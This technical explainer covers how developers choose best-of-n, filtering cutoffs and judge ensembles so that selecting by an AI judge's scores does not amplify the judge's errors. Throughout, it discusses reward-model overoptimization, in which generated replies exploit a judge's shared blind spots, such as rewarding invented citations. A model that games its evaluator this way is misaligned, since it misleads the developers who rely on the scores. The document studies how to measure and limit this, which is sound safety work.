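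The solution multiplies each reply's share by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if the score is below λ. To apply it, the developer draws N replies and uses their scores to find the λ at which these factors average 1. The developer then draws new replies and goes through them one at a time, accepting each with probability proportional to its factor, and returns the first accepted.

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.02. Then λ is 0.8, so the rule never returns a reply from the bottom 80 percent, and the factor rises in a straight line from 0 at a score of 0.8 to 10 at a score of 1. The table compares this with the other rules, each set to a maximum amplification of 10. It assumes percentile scores and, except for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, a large number of samples.

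| Rule | Factor at the median | At the 85th percentile | At the 95th percentile | At the top | Average percentile of picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 0.02 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 10 | 91 |
| Random from the top tenth | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 95 |
| Soft best-of-n, β = 10 | 0.07 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 10 | 90 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 9 | 0.06 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 10 | 90 |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.02 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 93 |

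Best-of-10, soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson are almost interchangeable here. All five rules would make a rare fault at the very top about ten times as common. In practice, they differ in that drawing more samples always increases selection strength under best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, while the other three rules let the developer draw more without increasing it.

The chi-squared rule's shortfall is guaranteed to be at most a constant times √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β, however large N becomes. A larger β reduces the loss from the judge's errors (the last term) but increases the loss from passing over good replies (the middle term). Actual quality can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level.

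Huang and colleagues tested the chi-squared rule on grade-school maths problems with the OASST reward model. The accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while that of the chi-squared rule levelled off without a comparable fall. Yu and colleagues object that the rule penalises all unusual replies equally, whether or not the judge is likely to be wrong about them. Sriraman and Block say that in these experiments a well-tuned best-of-n mostly matched or beat the rule on accuracy or on the number of samples needed.

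### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues apply pessimism to each answer separately, in a method they call caution. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the chat model. The predictor is less accurate on unusual answers than on familiar ones, so a large error suggests that the reward model's score may be unreliable. The method multiplies this error by a strength λ, subtracts the result from the reward model's score, and returns the answer with the highest adjusted score.

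Training the predictor requires prompts but no labels, and running it costs about as much as running the reward model. Yu and colleagues trained it only on answers to GSM8K problems, then tested it on GSM8K and the two harder benchmarks described earlier. These are the accuracies at n = 512:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
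| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks, but on the two harder ones, at this n, it did better alone than combined with the reward model's scores. The combined score also didn't eliminate overoptimization. On BIG-Bench Hard its accuracy peaked at 18.5 percent and then fell to 11.0, and even on GSM8K it ended 1.5 points below its peak.

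The penalty favours answers that look like the chat model's usual ones, and does not directly measure whether they are correct. On these benchmarks, such answers were more often right and more often in the required format. In the laundry problem described earlier, the penalty moved the wrong but impressive answer from near the top of 1,000 answers to 996th place. It would also count against a correct answer that took an unusual approach. It would do little about a common fault, because the predictor would have seen many examples of it in training.

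On GSM8K, the strength of the penalty mattered little within a fairly wide range. On a scale where 0 means the reward model alone and 1 means the penalty alone, accuracy at n = 512 was 76.0 percent at 0.4, 80.2 at 0.6 and 81.0 at 0.8. A predictor trained to copy a random network instead of the reward model did worse, reaching 74.9 percent at best. Making the predictor more accurate didn't help, because a very good one also predicts the activations for unusual answers and no longer flags them.

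### Several judges

If judges make different mistakes, an item that one overrates may get a lower score from the rest. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles of reward models help reduce overoptimization. A developer can average the judges' scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Taking the lowest is the strictest, because an item then needs a high score from every judge.

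In the worked example, making the fault a tenth as common raised the best n from 13 to about 85, so a second judge that caught nine out of ten faulty replies would let the developer select much harder. A second judge with the same blind spot as the first would not raise the best n.

The main difficulty with ensembles is that their members can share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models both for reranking answers and as the reward in reinforcement learning. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and they generalised best when their members came from separate pretraining runs, not just separate fine-tuning runs. But even those ensembles did not eliminate exploitation, because all their members shared some errors.

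Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put numbers on this. If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between them, the error of their average score has variance

σ²·[1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J]

Averaging the scores of J judges whose errors have correlation ρ gives the same error variance as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) judges with unrelated errors. At a correlation of 0.5, four judges are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the equivalent above two. In one test, four real judges were equivalent to about 1.5.

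Disagreement between judges is a poor warning sign for the same reason. If every judge overrates replies that cite invented studies by three points, their scores are the same as if those replies really were three points better. Analyzing the scores alone can't distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so a developer needs outside evidence, such as trusted labels, to find a shared error.

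Another test of ensembles used grade-school maths problems and a very small model that got only 3 percent of answers right. With 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, perfect selection would have reached 36.7 percent accuracy. Selecting by the average score of five judges reached 10.0 percent, and using the best single judge, chosen in advance on other problems, reached 7.5 percent. Compared with the typical single judge, the five together gained 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, including taking the lowest, did not clearly beat the plain average. The ensemble's choices were only slightly better than those of single judges, but its scores overstated quality much less.

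*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles of unbiased judges reduce overoptimization, but notes that developers often fine-tune all the members from one base model, so they share errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against several judges at once improved more smoothly than one trained against a single judge, but with longer training the judges' combined reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K fell. Reinforcement learning can search for shared weaknesses more actively than selection from a fixed pool can. Zhou's experiment with three judges from different model families had a similar result.

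### Is best-of-n suboptimal?

Huang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is suboptimal even with the best possible n, while Sriraman and Block conclude that it is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when n is well chosen. The two results are compatible because they use different objectives and different definitions of judge error.

Huang and colleagues measure the average quality of the selected replies, while Sriraman and Block measure win rate, which is how often the selected reply beats a random one. A reply at the 99th percentile of true quality wins 99 percent of comparisons, and one at the 99.99th percentile wins less than one percentage point more. If the second reply is ten times as valuable, a developer who wants to raise average quality has a strong reason to search for it with a very large n, which also turns up more of the judge's rare errors. A developer who wants to raise win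 rate has almost no reason to search that far. The examples Huang and colleagues use to show that best-of-n is suboptimal depend on rare replies of this kind.

Win rate also doesn't reflect how bad a bad reply is. In the worked example, average quality peaks near n = 13 and win rate near n = 15, so the choice of objective hardly matters. If the faulty replies had a quality of −30 instead of −3, average quality would peak at n = 2, but win rate would still peak near 15 because the faulty replies already lose almost every comparison at −3. The win-rate result is therefore little reassurance for a developer worried about rare but serious harm.

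The definitions of judge error differ in a similar way. A judge whose scores were exactly twice the true quality would have a large squared error, but its pairwise error would be zero because it would put every pair in the right order. Pairwise error is the better measure here, since best-of-n would pick the best reply every time. But a judge with a tiny pairwise error can still be badly wrong about a few replies, and Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in average quality.

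The disagreement disappears when answers are either right or wrong, because average quality and win rate then rise and fall together. In that case, both papers find that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. Huang and colleagues also find this for graded quality, as long as no reply is many times more common in the target than in the pool. Sriraman and Block prove that the chi-squared rule can be worse than the top-fraction rule by an arbitrarily large factor for win rate on graded tasks. Both papers show that as n grows, the judge's errors eventually outweigh the benefit of more samples.

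Each of these rules still has a strength setting: M for the top-fraction rule, μ for Best-of-Poisson, β for soft best-of-n and the chi-squared penalty, and λ for caution. Using an ensemble still requires choosing n. The theoretical formulas for the best setting depend on the judge's true error and on how well the pool covers good replies, and a developer rarely knows either. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, instead uses examples with known judge scores and true quality.

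## How to choose a cutoff or an n

A developer needs trusted labels to find the selection strength at which true quality peaks. The developer can use labels from a single pool to estimate true quality at many cutoffs and values of n, without repeating the selection for each one.

### Estimating the whole curve from one pool

For a cutoff, the developer ranks the pool by judge score and averages the labels of the top 50 percent, the top 10 percent and so on. For best-of-n, the developer can draw n replies to a prompt, label the one with the highest judge score and repeat, but this is inefficient, because 100 trials of best-of-64 take 6,400 replies and give an estimate for only one value of n.

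Nakano, Hilton and colleagues describe a better method in *WebGPT* (2021), a report on a model that answers questions by browsing the web. They draw N replies once, rank them by judge score and consider every possible set of n. The reply ranked i from the bottom wins a set if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, it wins C(i−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) possible sets, so its weight is

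C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

The estimate is the sum of each reply's true quality times its weight. It is unbiased, meaning that over many random pools it averages to the correct value for any n up to N.

Suppose a pool has five replies whose true quality, from the lowest judge score to the highest, is 2, 5, 4, 8 and 3.

| n | Weights, lowest score to highest | Estimated true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 4.4 |
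| 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3.0 |

Quality peaks at n = 2 because the judge overrated the last reply. A real pool must be much larger, since the estimate at n = 5 depends on a single label. For a large pool of N labelled replies, the estimate is about as precise as a plain average of 2N/n labels, so with 1,000 replies and n = 100 it is only as precise as an average of about 20. Replies that tie on judge score share their combined weight equally.

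With many prompts, the developer computes the curve for each prompt and averages the curves. Replies to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so error bars should come from resampling whole prompts, as Landesberg did 1,000 times. The curve is often flat near its peak, so a sensible choice is the smallest n whose quality is within the margin of error of the best. The height of a noisy curve's peak is partly due to luck, so the developer should measure quality at the chosen n again on fresh prompts.

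### HedgeTune and its theorem

HedgeTune, the tuning algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the point where the curve stops rising. It first converts the judge scores of the labelled items to percentiles. If Q(u) is the true quality at percentile u, the slope of the best-of-n curve is

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · u^(n−1) du

The algorithm finds the n at which this slope is zero and rounds it to a whole number. The factor 1 + n·ln u is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 10, this is about the 90th percentile. The slope is zero when the items above and below that percentile are equally good on a weighted average.

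The same method works for other rules. For soft best-of-n with many samples, the best β is the one at which true quality and judge percentile are uncorrelated among the selected replies. For Best-of-Poisson, the algorithm solves a similar equation for μ.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on 60,000 replies to one prompt, with a judge they had deliberately corrupted. The judge's scores equalled true quality except in the top few percent of the ranking, where true quality fell as the score rose. HedgeTune found the peak in true quality for both best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. When the corruption affected the top 5 percent, soft selection with a tuned β gave about 10 percent higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50.

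They then trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used a larger reward model as the gold judge. When quality rose and then fell as selection got harder, the tuned settings reached the peak. The best setting was no selection when the small reward model was wrong throughout. But this test used 12,600 gold scores for each of 800 prompts, or about ten million. It shows that the method can find a peak when labels are plentiful, but gives little evidence of how well it would work with a few hundred human ratings.

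Searching for a single zero is safe only if the curve turns at most once. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that guarantees this for best-of-n with any bounded, non-negative true quality. As stated, it is too broad. Suppose true quality at percentile u is

Q(u) = 2 + u − 2u^10 + 5u^1000

This stays between 0 and 6. The average of u^k among best-of-n winners is n/(n + k), so the average true quality is

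2 + n/(n+1) − 2n/(n+10) + 5n/(n+1000)

| n | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 2.34 |
| 50 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 3.52 |

The curve rises, falls and rises again. A developer who stopped at the first zero would choose n = 2 and miss the much better results at n = 1,000. Khalaf and colleagues assign a curve to one of their four patterns by the slope of Q at the bottom and top of the ranking. Both slopes are positive here, so this curve would fall under "monotonic improvement" in their table, although quality falls by a third between n = 2 and n = 50.

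The error is in the appendix proof, which relies on a theorem by Samuel Karlin. The theorem limits how many times the average of a fixed function of u can change sign as the distribution of u varies within a family. Khalaf and colleagues apply it to Q(u)(1/n + ln u), which the theorem doesn't cover because that function changes with n.

An extra condition restores the result: true quality must itself turn at most once as u rises. Integrating by parts puts the slope in the form

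∫ Q′(u) · (−ln u) · u^n du

where Q′ is the slope of Q. Only u^n now depends on n. Suppose quality rises up to some percentile v and falls above it. As n grows, u^n shrinks faster below v than above it, so the positive part of the integral loses ground to the negative part. Once the slope turns negative, it stays negative. The same argument with the signs reversed covers quality that falls and then rises. In the counterexample, Q turns near the 72nd percentile and again near the 99.4th, so the condition fails.

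A developer needs labels near the top of the ranking to check this condition. It is therefore safer to plot the whole estimated curve than to solve for a single zero, and to treat any n beyond the labelled range as untested.

### Where to put the trusted labels

A developer choosing which items to label does better to have the judge score a large pool, divide the ranking into bands, and label a random sample from each. If the developer instead labels 1,000 items chosen at random, only about 10 will be in the top 1 percent by judge score, even though about 63 percent of winners at n = 100 come from that top 1 percent.

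| Percentile band | Labels if 1,000 are random | Labels if banded | Share of best-of-10 winners | Share of best-of-100 winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 90th | 900 | 100 | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 90th to 99th | 90 | 300 | 56% | 37% |
| 99th to 99.9th | 9 | 300 | 9% | 54% |
| Top 0.1% | 1 | 300 | 1% | 10% |

In best-of-n, the band of judge scores from percentile a to percentile b, written as fractions, supplies a share b^n − a^n of the winners. Multiplying each band's average quality by its share and adding the results estimates the winners' average quality for any n. This treats the labelled items as typical of their band, so a band in which quality changes sharply needs to be split. The percentiles must be calculated separately for each prompt. The judge can score 1,000 replies to each of many prompts, and people then label only a few of the replies to each one.

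Labeling a random sample of the kept items is also the easiest way to put an upper bound on the rate of a serious fault. If 100 sampled items contain no fault, the fault rate among kept items is below 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, because at a rate of 3 percent the chance of seeing none would be 0.97^100, or just under 5 percent. One fault in the 100 raises the bound to about 4.7 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes about 300 labels without a fault.

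Labelling items from the unselected pool gives a much weaker guarantee about the kept set than labelling the kept items themselves. If 1,000 random items from the pool have no faults, the upper limit on the pool's fault rate is 0.3 percent. But keeping only the top-scoring 10 percent can multiply that rate by ten, because all the faulty items may be among those kept. The limit for the kept set is then 3 percent, the same as from 100 fault-free labels in the kept set.

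The share of faulty items that a filter removes differs from the share of kept items that are faulty. The perfect-10 filter in *DKL* removed about 71 percent of the question–answer pairs that people had marked as ill-formed, so about 29 percent got through the strictest cutoff the scale allows. If 10 percent of the pool were ill-formed and the filter kept 74 percent of all pairs, about 4 percent of the kept pairs would be ill-formed. If 30 percent of the pool were ill-formed, about 12 percent of the kept pairs would be.

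### Cutoffs with a statistical guarantee

A developer may want a guarantee about the kept items without modelling the whole curve. Predictions that are reliable on average don't provide one. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows this with a search for drug molecules in which only 3 percent of candidates are active. When a standard method was right for 90 percent of all molecules, about 80 percent of those it marked as active were inactive. When it was right for 99 percent, more than 35 percent of those it marked as active were still inactive.

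Their solution, conformal selection, limits the expected share of bad items among those kept. For an AI judge, it works as follows:

1. Decide what counts as a bad item and choose the largest acceptable share of them, q.
2. Draw L items at random from the same source as the pool and give them trusted labels.
3. For each of the m unlabelled items, count the bad labelled items with a higher judge score, add one, and divide by L + 1. This is the item's p-value, and a small value is evidence that the item is good.
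4. Sort the p-values and find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most q·k/m. Keep those k items.

The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit false discoveries when running many tests at once. If B bad labelled items score above the cutoff, it amounts to finding the largest k for which

(m/k) · (B + 1)/(L + 1) ≤ q

The left side is roughly the estimated share of bad items among those kept. With 999 labels, a pool of 100,000 and q = 5 percent, the developer may keep 10,000 items if at most four bad labelled items score above the cutoff. Because the formula adds one to that count, the developer cannot use these labels to certify a keep fraction below 2 percent, even if every labelled item near the top is good.

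The guarantee assumes that labelled and unlabelled items are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as when both come from one random draw. The developer must also fix the judge and the definition of "bad" without using these labels. Labelling extra high-scoring items breaks exchangeability. A developer who wants to select hard can instead apply a mild cutoff first, treat the survivors as the new pool, and label a random sample of them. If the first cutoff keeps 10 percent, a developer with 999 labels can certify a selection as small as 0.2 percent of the original pool.

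Because q limits an average over repeated uses, a single batch can exceed it. The guarantee also covers the kept items only as a group. In the example, the 500 faulty replies could have the 500 highest scores, with 9,500 good ones below them, and the set would still meet the 5 percent target. So a cutoff certified for a training set doesn't make it safe to serve the top reply.

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) apply the method to the outputs of large AI models in *Conformal Alignment*. They train a predictor on labelled outputs and keep new outputs whose predicted score passes a threshold set from the data. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) extends this to a stream of answers from a language model.

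*Filtering with Confidence* (Wu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method for synthetic training data. A model writes several variations of each real example, a cheap judge scores them all, and a better judge scores a random subset. The method uses both sets of scores to calibrate a separate cutoff for each example, aiming to limit how many bad variations pass. Classifiers trained with the added data scored up to 40 points higher on a standard 100-point accuracy measure than those trained without it, but only up to 4 points higher than those trained with data from other filters. Most of the largest gain therefore came from having more data rather than from the calibrated cutoff.

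Even a perfect judge cannot meet some targets at a given keep fraction. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that reducing the share of bad items from μ to α requires any filter to discard at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the pool. If 24 percent of the pool is bad and the target is 10 percent, the filter must discard at least 15.6 percent of the items, which is the share a perfect judge would remove. A developer can check whether a target is feasible in advance by estimating μ from a small random sample.

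Kotte then scans cutoffs from the strictest down. At each one, the method adds a safety margin to the error rate among the labelled items that pass. It stops at the first cutoff where the total exceeds the target and chooses the one just before it. The true error rate at the chosen cutoff is within the target with a chosen confidence, 90 percent in the experiments. Starting from the strictest cutoff is also safer when errors are concentrated among the highest scores, because the scan fails at once, whereas conformal selection can pass over them to a milder cutoff.

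The margin can make the method very conservative. With 100 labelled items above the cutoff and no errors, the lowest error rate that Kotte's simplest formula can certify is 12 percent, and a sharper formula lowers this to 7 percent. For yes-or-no labels, the exact calculation used above for faults gives 2.3 percent at the same confidence. The strictest cutoff has the fewest labelled items above it, so the developer should start the scan at a cutoff with enough labels. With the exact calculation, a target error rate of 5 percent at 95 percent confidence needs at least 59 labels without an error.

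Other methods decide which of a judge's verdicts to trust. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows a judge each pair of replies in both orders and averages its preferences, so that a bias towards one position makes the judge look less certain. It accepts only verdicts above a certainty threshold. To set the threshold, it takes the labelled pairs that would pass, subtracts α, the target error rate, for each correct verdict and adds 1 − α for each wrong one. The total must be −1 or lower. At α = 10 percent, this requires ten correct verdicts if there are no errors, and nine more for each error. Across three benchmarks, between 9.7 and 9.9 percent of accepted verdicts were wrong, just within the target.

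Their theorem is too strong in stating that, for any judge, the error rate among accepted verdicts is at most α. Suppose a judge is wrong on 30 percent of pairs, however certain it appears. Its ten most certain verdicts on the labelled pairs have a 2.8 percent chance of all being correct, in which case the rule accepts new verdicts. The rule would usually accept none, but whenever it accepted any, 30 percent of them would be wrong. Jin and Candès avoid this problem by counting an empty selection as having no errors, and Kotte avoids it by allowing a stated chance of failure.

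*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a framework for uncertain cases, in which the judge first searches the web and then passes the case to a person if its verdict is still uncertain. The search could help the judge detect invented studies.

Guarantees of this kind need testing on real data. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports how often accepted verdicts reached a guaranteed 85 percent agreement with people. Its best method, used with a series of three judges, reached that level in 94.8 percent of random splits on one dataset but only 51.6 percent on another. Some of the misses are sampling noise in the test set, but a developer who relied on the guarantee would often have got less agreement than it specified.

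### Without trusted labels

Developers who can't get trusted labels often use a second judge. For *From Procedures to Permissions*, a 2026 project on limiting what AI agents may access, the judge GLM-5.2 kept 2,871 of 4,413 training examples. Before this filtering, the researchers had GPT-6 Sol judge 100 random examples, and the two models agreed on 91.

That figure covers kept and rejected examples together. If about 65 of the 100 passed, GPT-6 Sol might have rejected anywhere from none to nine of them (14 percent). The researchers could have measured the rejection rate among kept examples by having GPT-6 Sol judge 100 of them. Neither check would reveal a fault that both models miss.

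Such shared errors can make quality appear to peak too late or not at all. In the earlier example, 0.5 percent of replies have a fault, their true quality is −3, and best-of-n peaks at n = 13. If the second judge catches half of the faulty replies but rates the other half at +3, its scores for faulty replies average 0, and quality measured by its scores peaks near n = 38. True quality at n = 38 is only 0.36, compared with 0.59 at n = 13. If the second judge missed every faulty reply, quality measured by its scores would never fall as n increased.

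*WebGPT* used a second reward model trained on separate comparisons. The second model's scores predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but the researchers expected it to overestimate quality at large enough n. So if a second judge's scores fall, that is a good reason to stop, but a continued rise is only weak evidence that selecting harder is safe.

Requiring several judges to agree can remove some errors, but it leaves fewer examples. In *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), one judge kept 16,147 examples, two in agreement kept 9,312, and three kept 6,438. Classification accuracy rose from 91.0 percent with one judge to 91.5 with two and 92.1 with three. The researchers measured accuracy on the examples that remained, so part of this small rise may come from dropping difficult ones.

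A developer can also set a limit from an assumed fault rate. If at most a share e of the pool has the fault, and the developer can tolerate a share t among the selected items, the maximum amplification should be no more than t/e. A fault rate of 0.1 percent and a tolerance of 2 percent give a limit of 20. To stay within it, the developer could keep at least 5 percent of the pool, use best-of-n with n no higher than 20, or draw more samples and apply Sriraman and Block's top-fraction rule with M = 20.

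This limit is only as accurate as the assumed rate of the fault. If the fault is five times as common as assumed, up to 10 percent of the selected items could have it. Past incidents or an automatic check, such as looking up every cited study in a database, can give a better starting estimate of the rate. The KL budget of about log(pM) from Aouad and colleagues is too loose to replace this limit.

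### A worked decision

Suppose a developer has 200,000 replies and wants 4,000 for training. The judge is useful but sometimes gives top scores to replies that cite invented studies. The developer would give up one standard deviation of quality on each of ten replies to keep one such reply out, so each such reply counts as −10 standard deviations.

The developer labels 300 random replies from the top 10 percent and 300 from the top 2 percent, and finds invented studies in 6 of the first group (2 percent) and 30 of the second (10 percent). Both rates imply about 400 faulty replies, or 0.2 percent of the whole pool, so nearly all of them are in the top 2 percent. Ratings of the other replies are consistent with a correlation of 0.5 between judge score and true quality.

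After keeping a fraction p of the replies, the faulty share is 0.2 percent divided by p. The net value is the average quality of the other kept replies times their share, minus the faulty share times the penalty for a faulty reply. The table also shows the net value for a lower and a higher penalty.

| Keep fraction | Faulty share | Average quality of other replies | Net value, cost 3 | Net value, cost 10 | Net value, cost 50 |
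|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.7% | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 1% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 2% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.66 | −0.14 |
| 5% | 4% | 1.04 | 0.88 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 2% | 10% | 1.23 | 0.81 | 0.11 | −3.89 |

With a penalty of 10, the best choice is to keep about 10 percent of replies, which leaves 20,000. The developer then draws 4,000 of these at random for training, so that every row has a training set of the same size, as in the fixed-size filtering tests described earlier. If the developer served replies by best-of-n instead, the best n would be about 11 at the same fault rate and penalty.

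The fault rate is uncertain, so the developer should check whether a higher one would change the decision. Thirty faults in 300 labels are compatible with a rate of up to about 13 percent in the top 2 percent, or 0.27 percent of the pool. At that rate, keeping 10 percent and keeping 15 percent would be about equally good, so the decision would not change. The decision depends more on the cost. The developer should keep about 5 percent at a cost of 3 and about 30 percent at a cost of 50.

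Before training, the developer labels 300 fresh replies from the 20,000 that passed. If the estimate is right, about six will have the fault, and the chance of finding eleven or more is only about 4 percent. Finding that many would be a reason to choose a milder cutoff or look for a way to remove the fault directly.

### When to choose again

The chosen cutoff or n applies to one generator, one judge and one mix of prompts. A new chat model may invent studies five times as often, and the same 10 percent cutoff would then let through up to five times as many. Each round of training on selected replies produces a new generator. A new judge version or a reworded rubric can change which replies score highest, even if the average score stays the same.

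Changes in the prompts can be just as serious. Kotte set cutoffs on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's error rate was above the target. The selected outputs missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the cutoff after each labelled output did no better on these transfers. But the update rule as printed relaxes the cutoff after errors and tightens it after correct answers, so this is weak evidence against adjusting cutoffs over time.

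A developer can spot some problems without new labels. If a cutoff of 8 used to keep 20 percent of replies and now keeps 30, either the replies or the judge has changed. Rescoring a few hundred saved replies shows which, because their text is fixed and any shift in their scores comes from the judge. A change in the length of the kept replies, or in how many tie for the top score, is also worth investigating. A rare fault can spread without affecting any of these figures, so the developer also needs to label a fresh sample of kept replies after each change of generator, judge or prompts.
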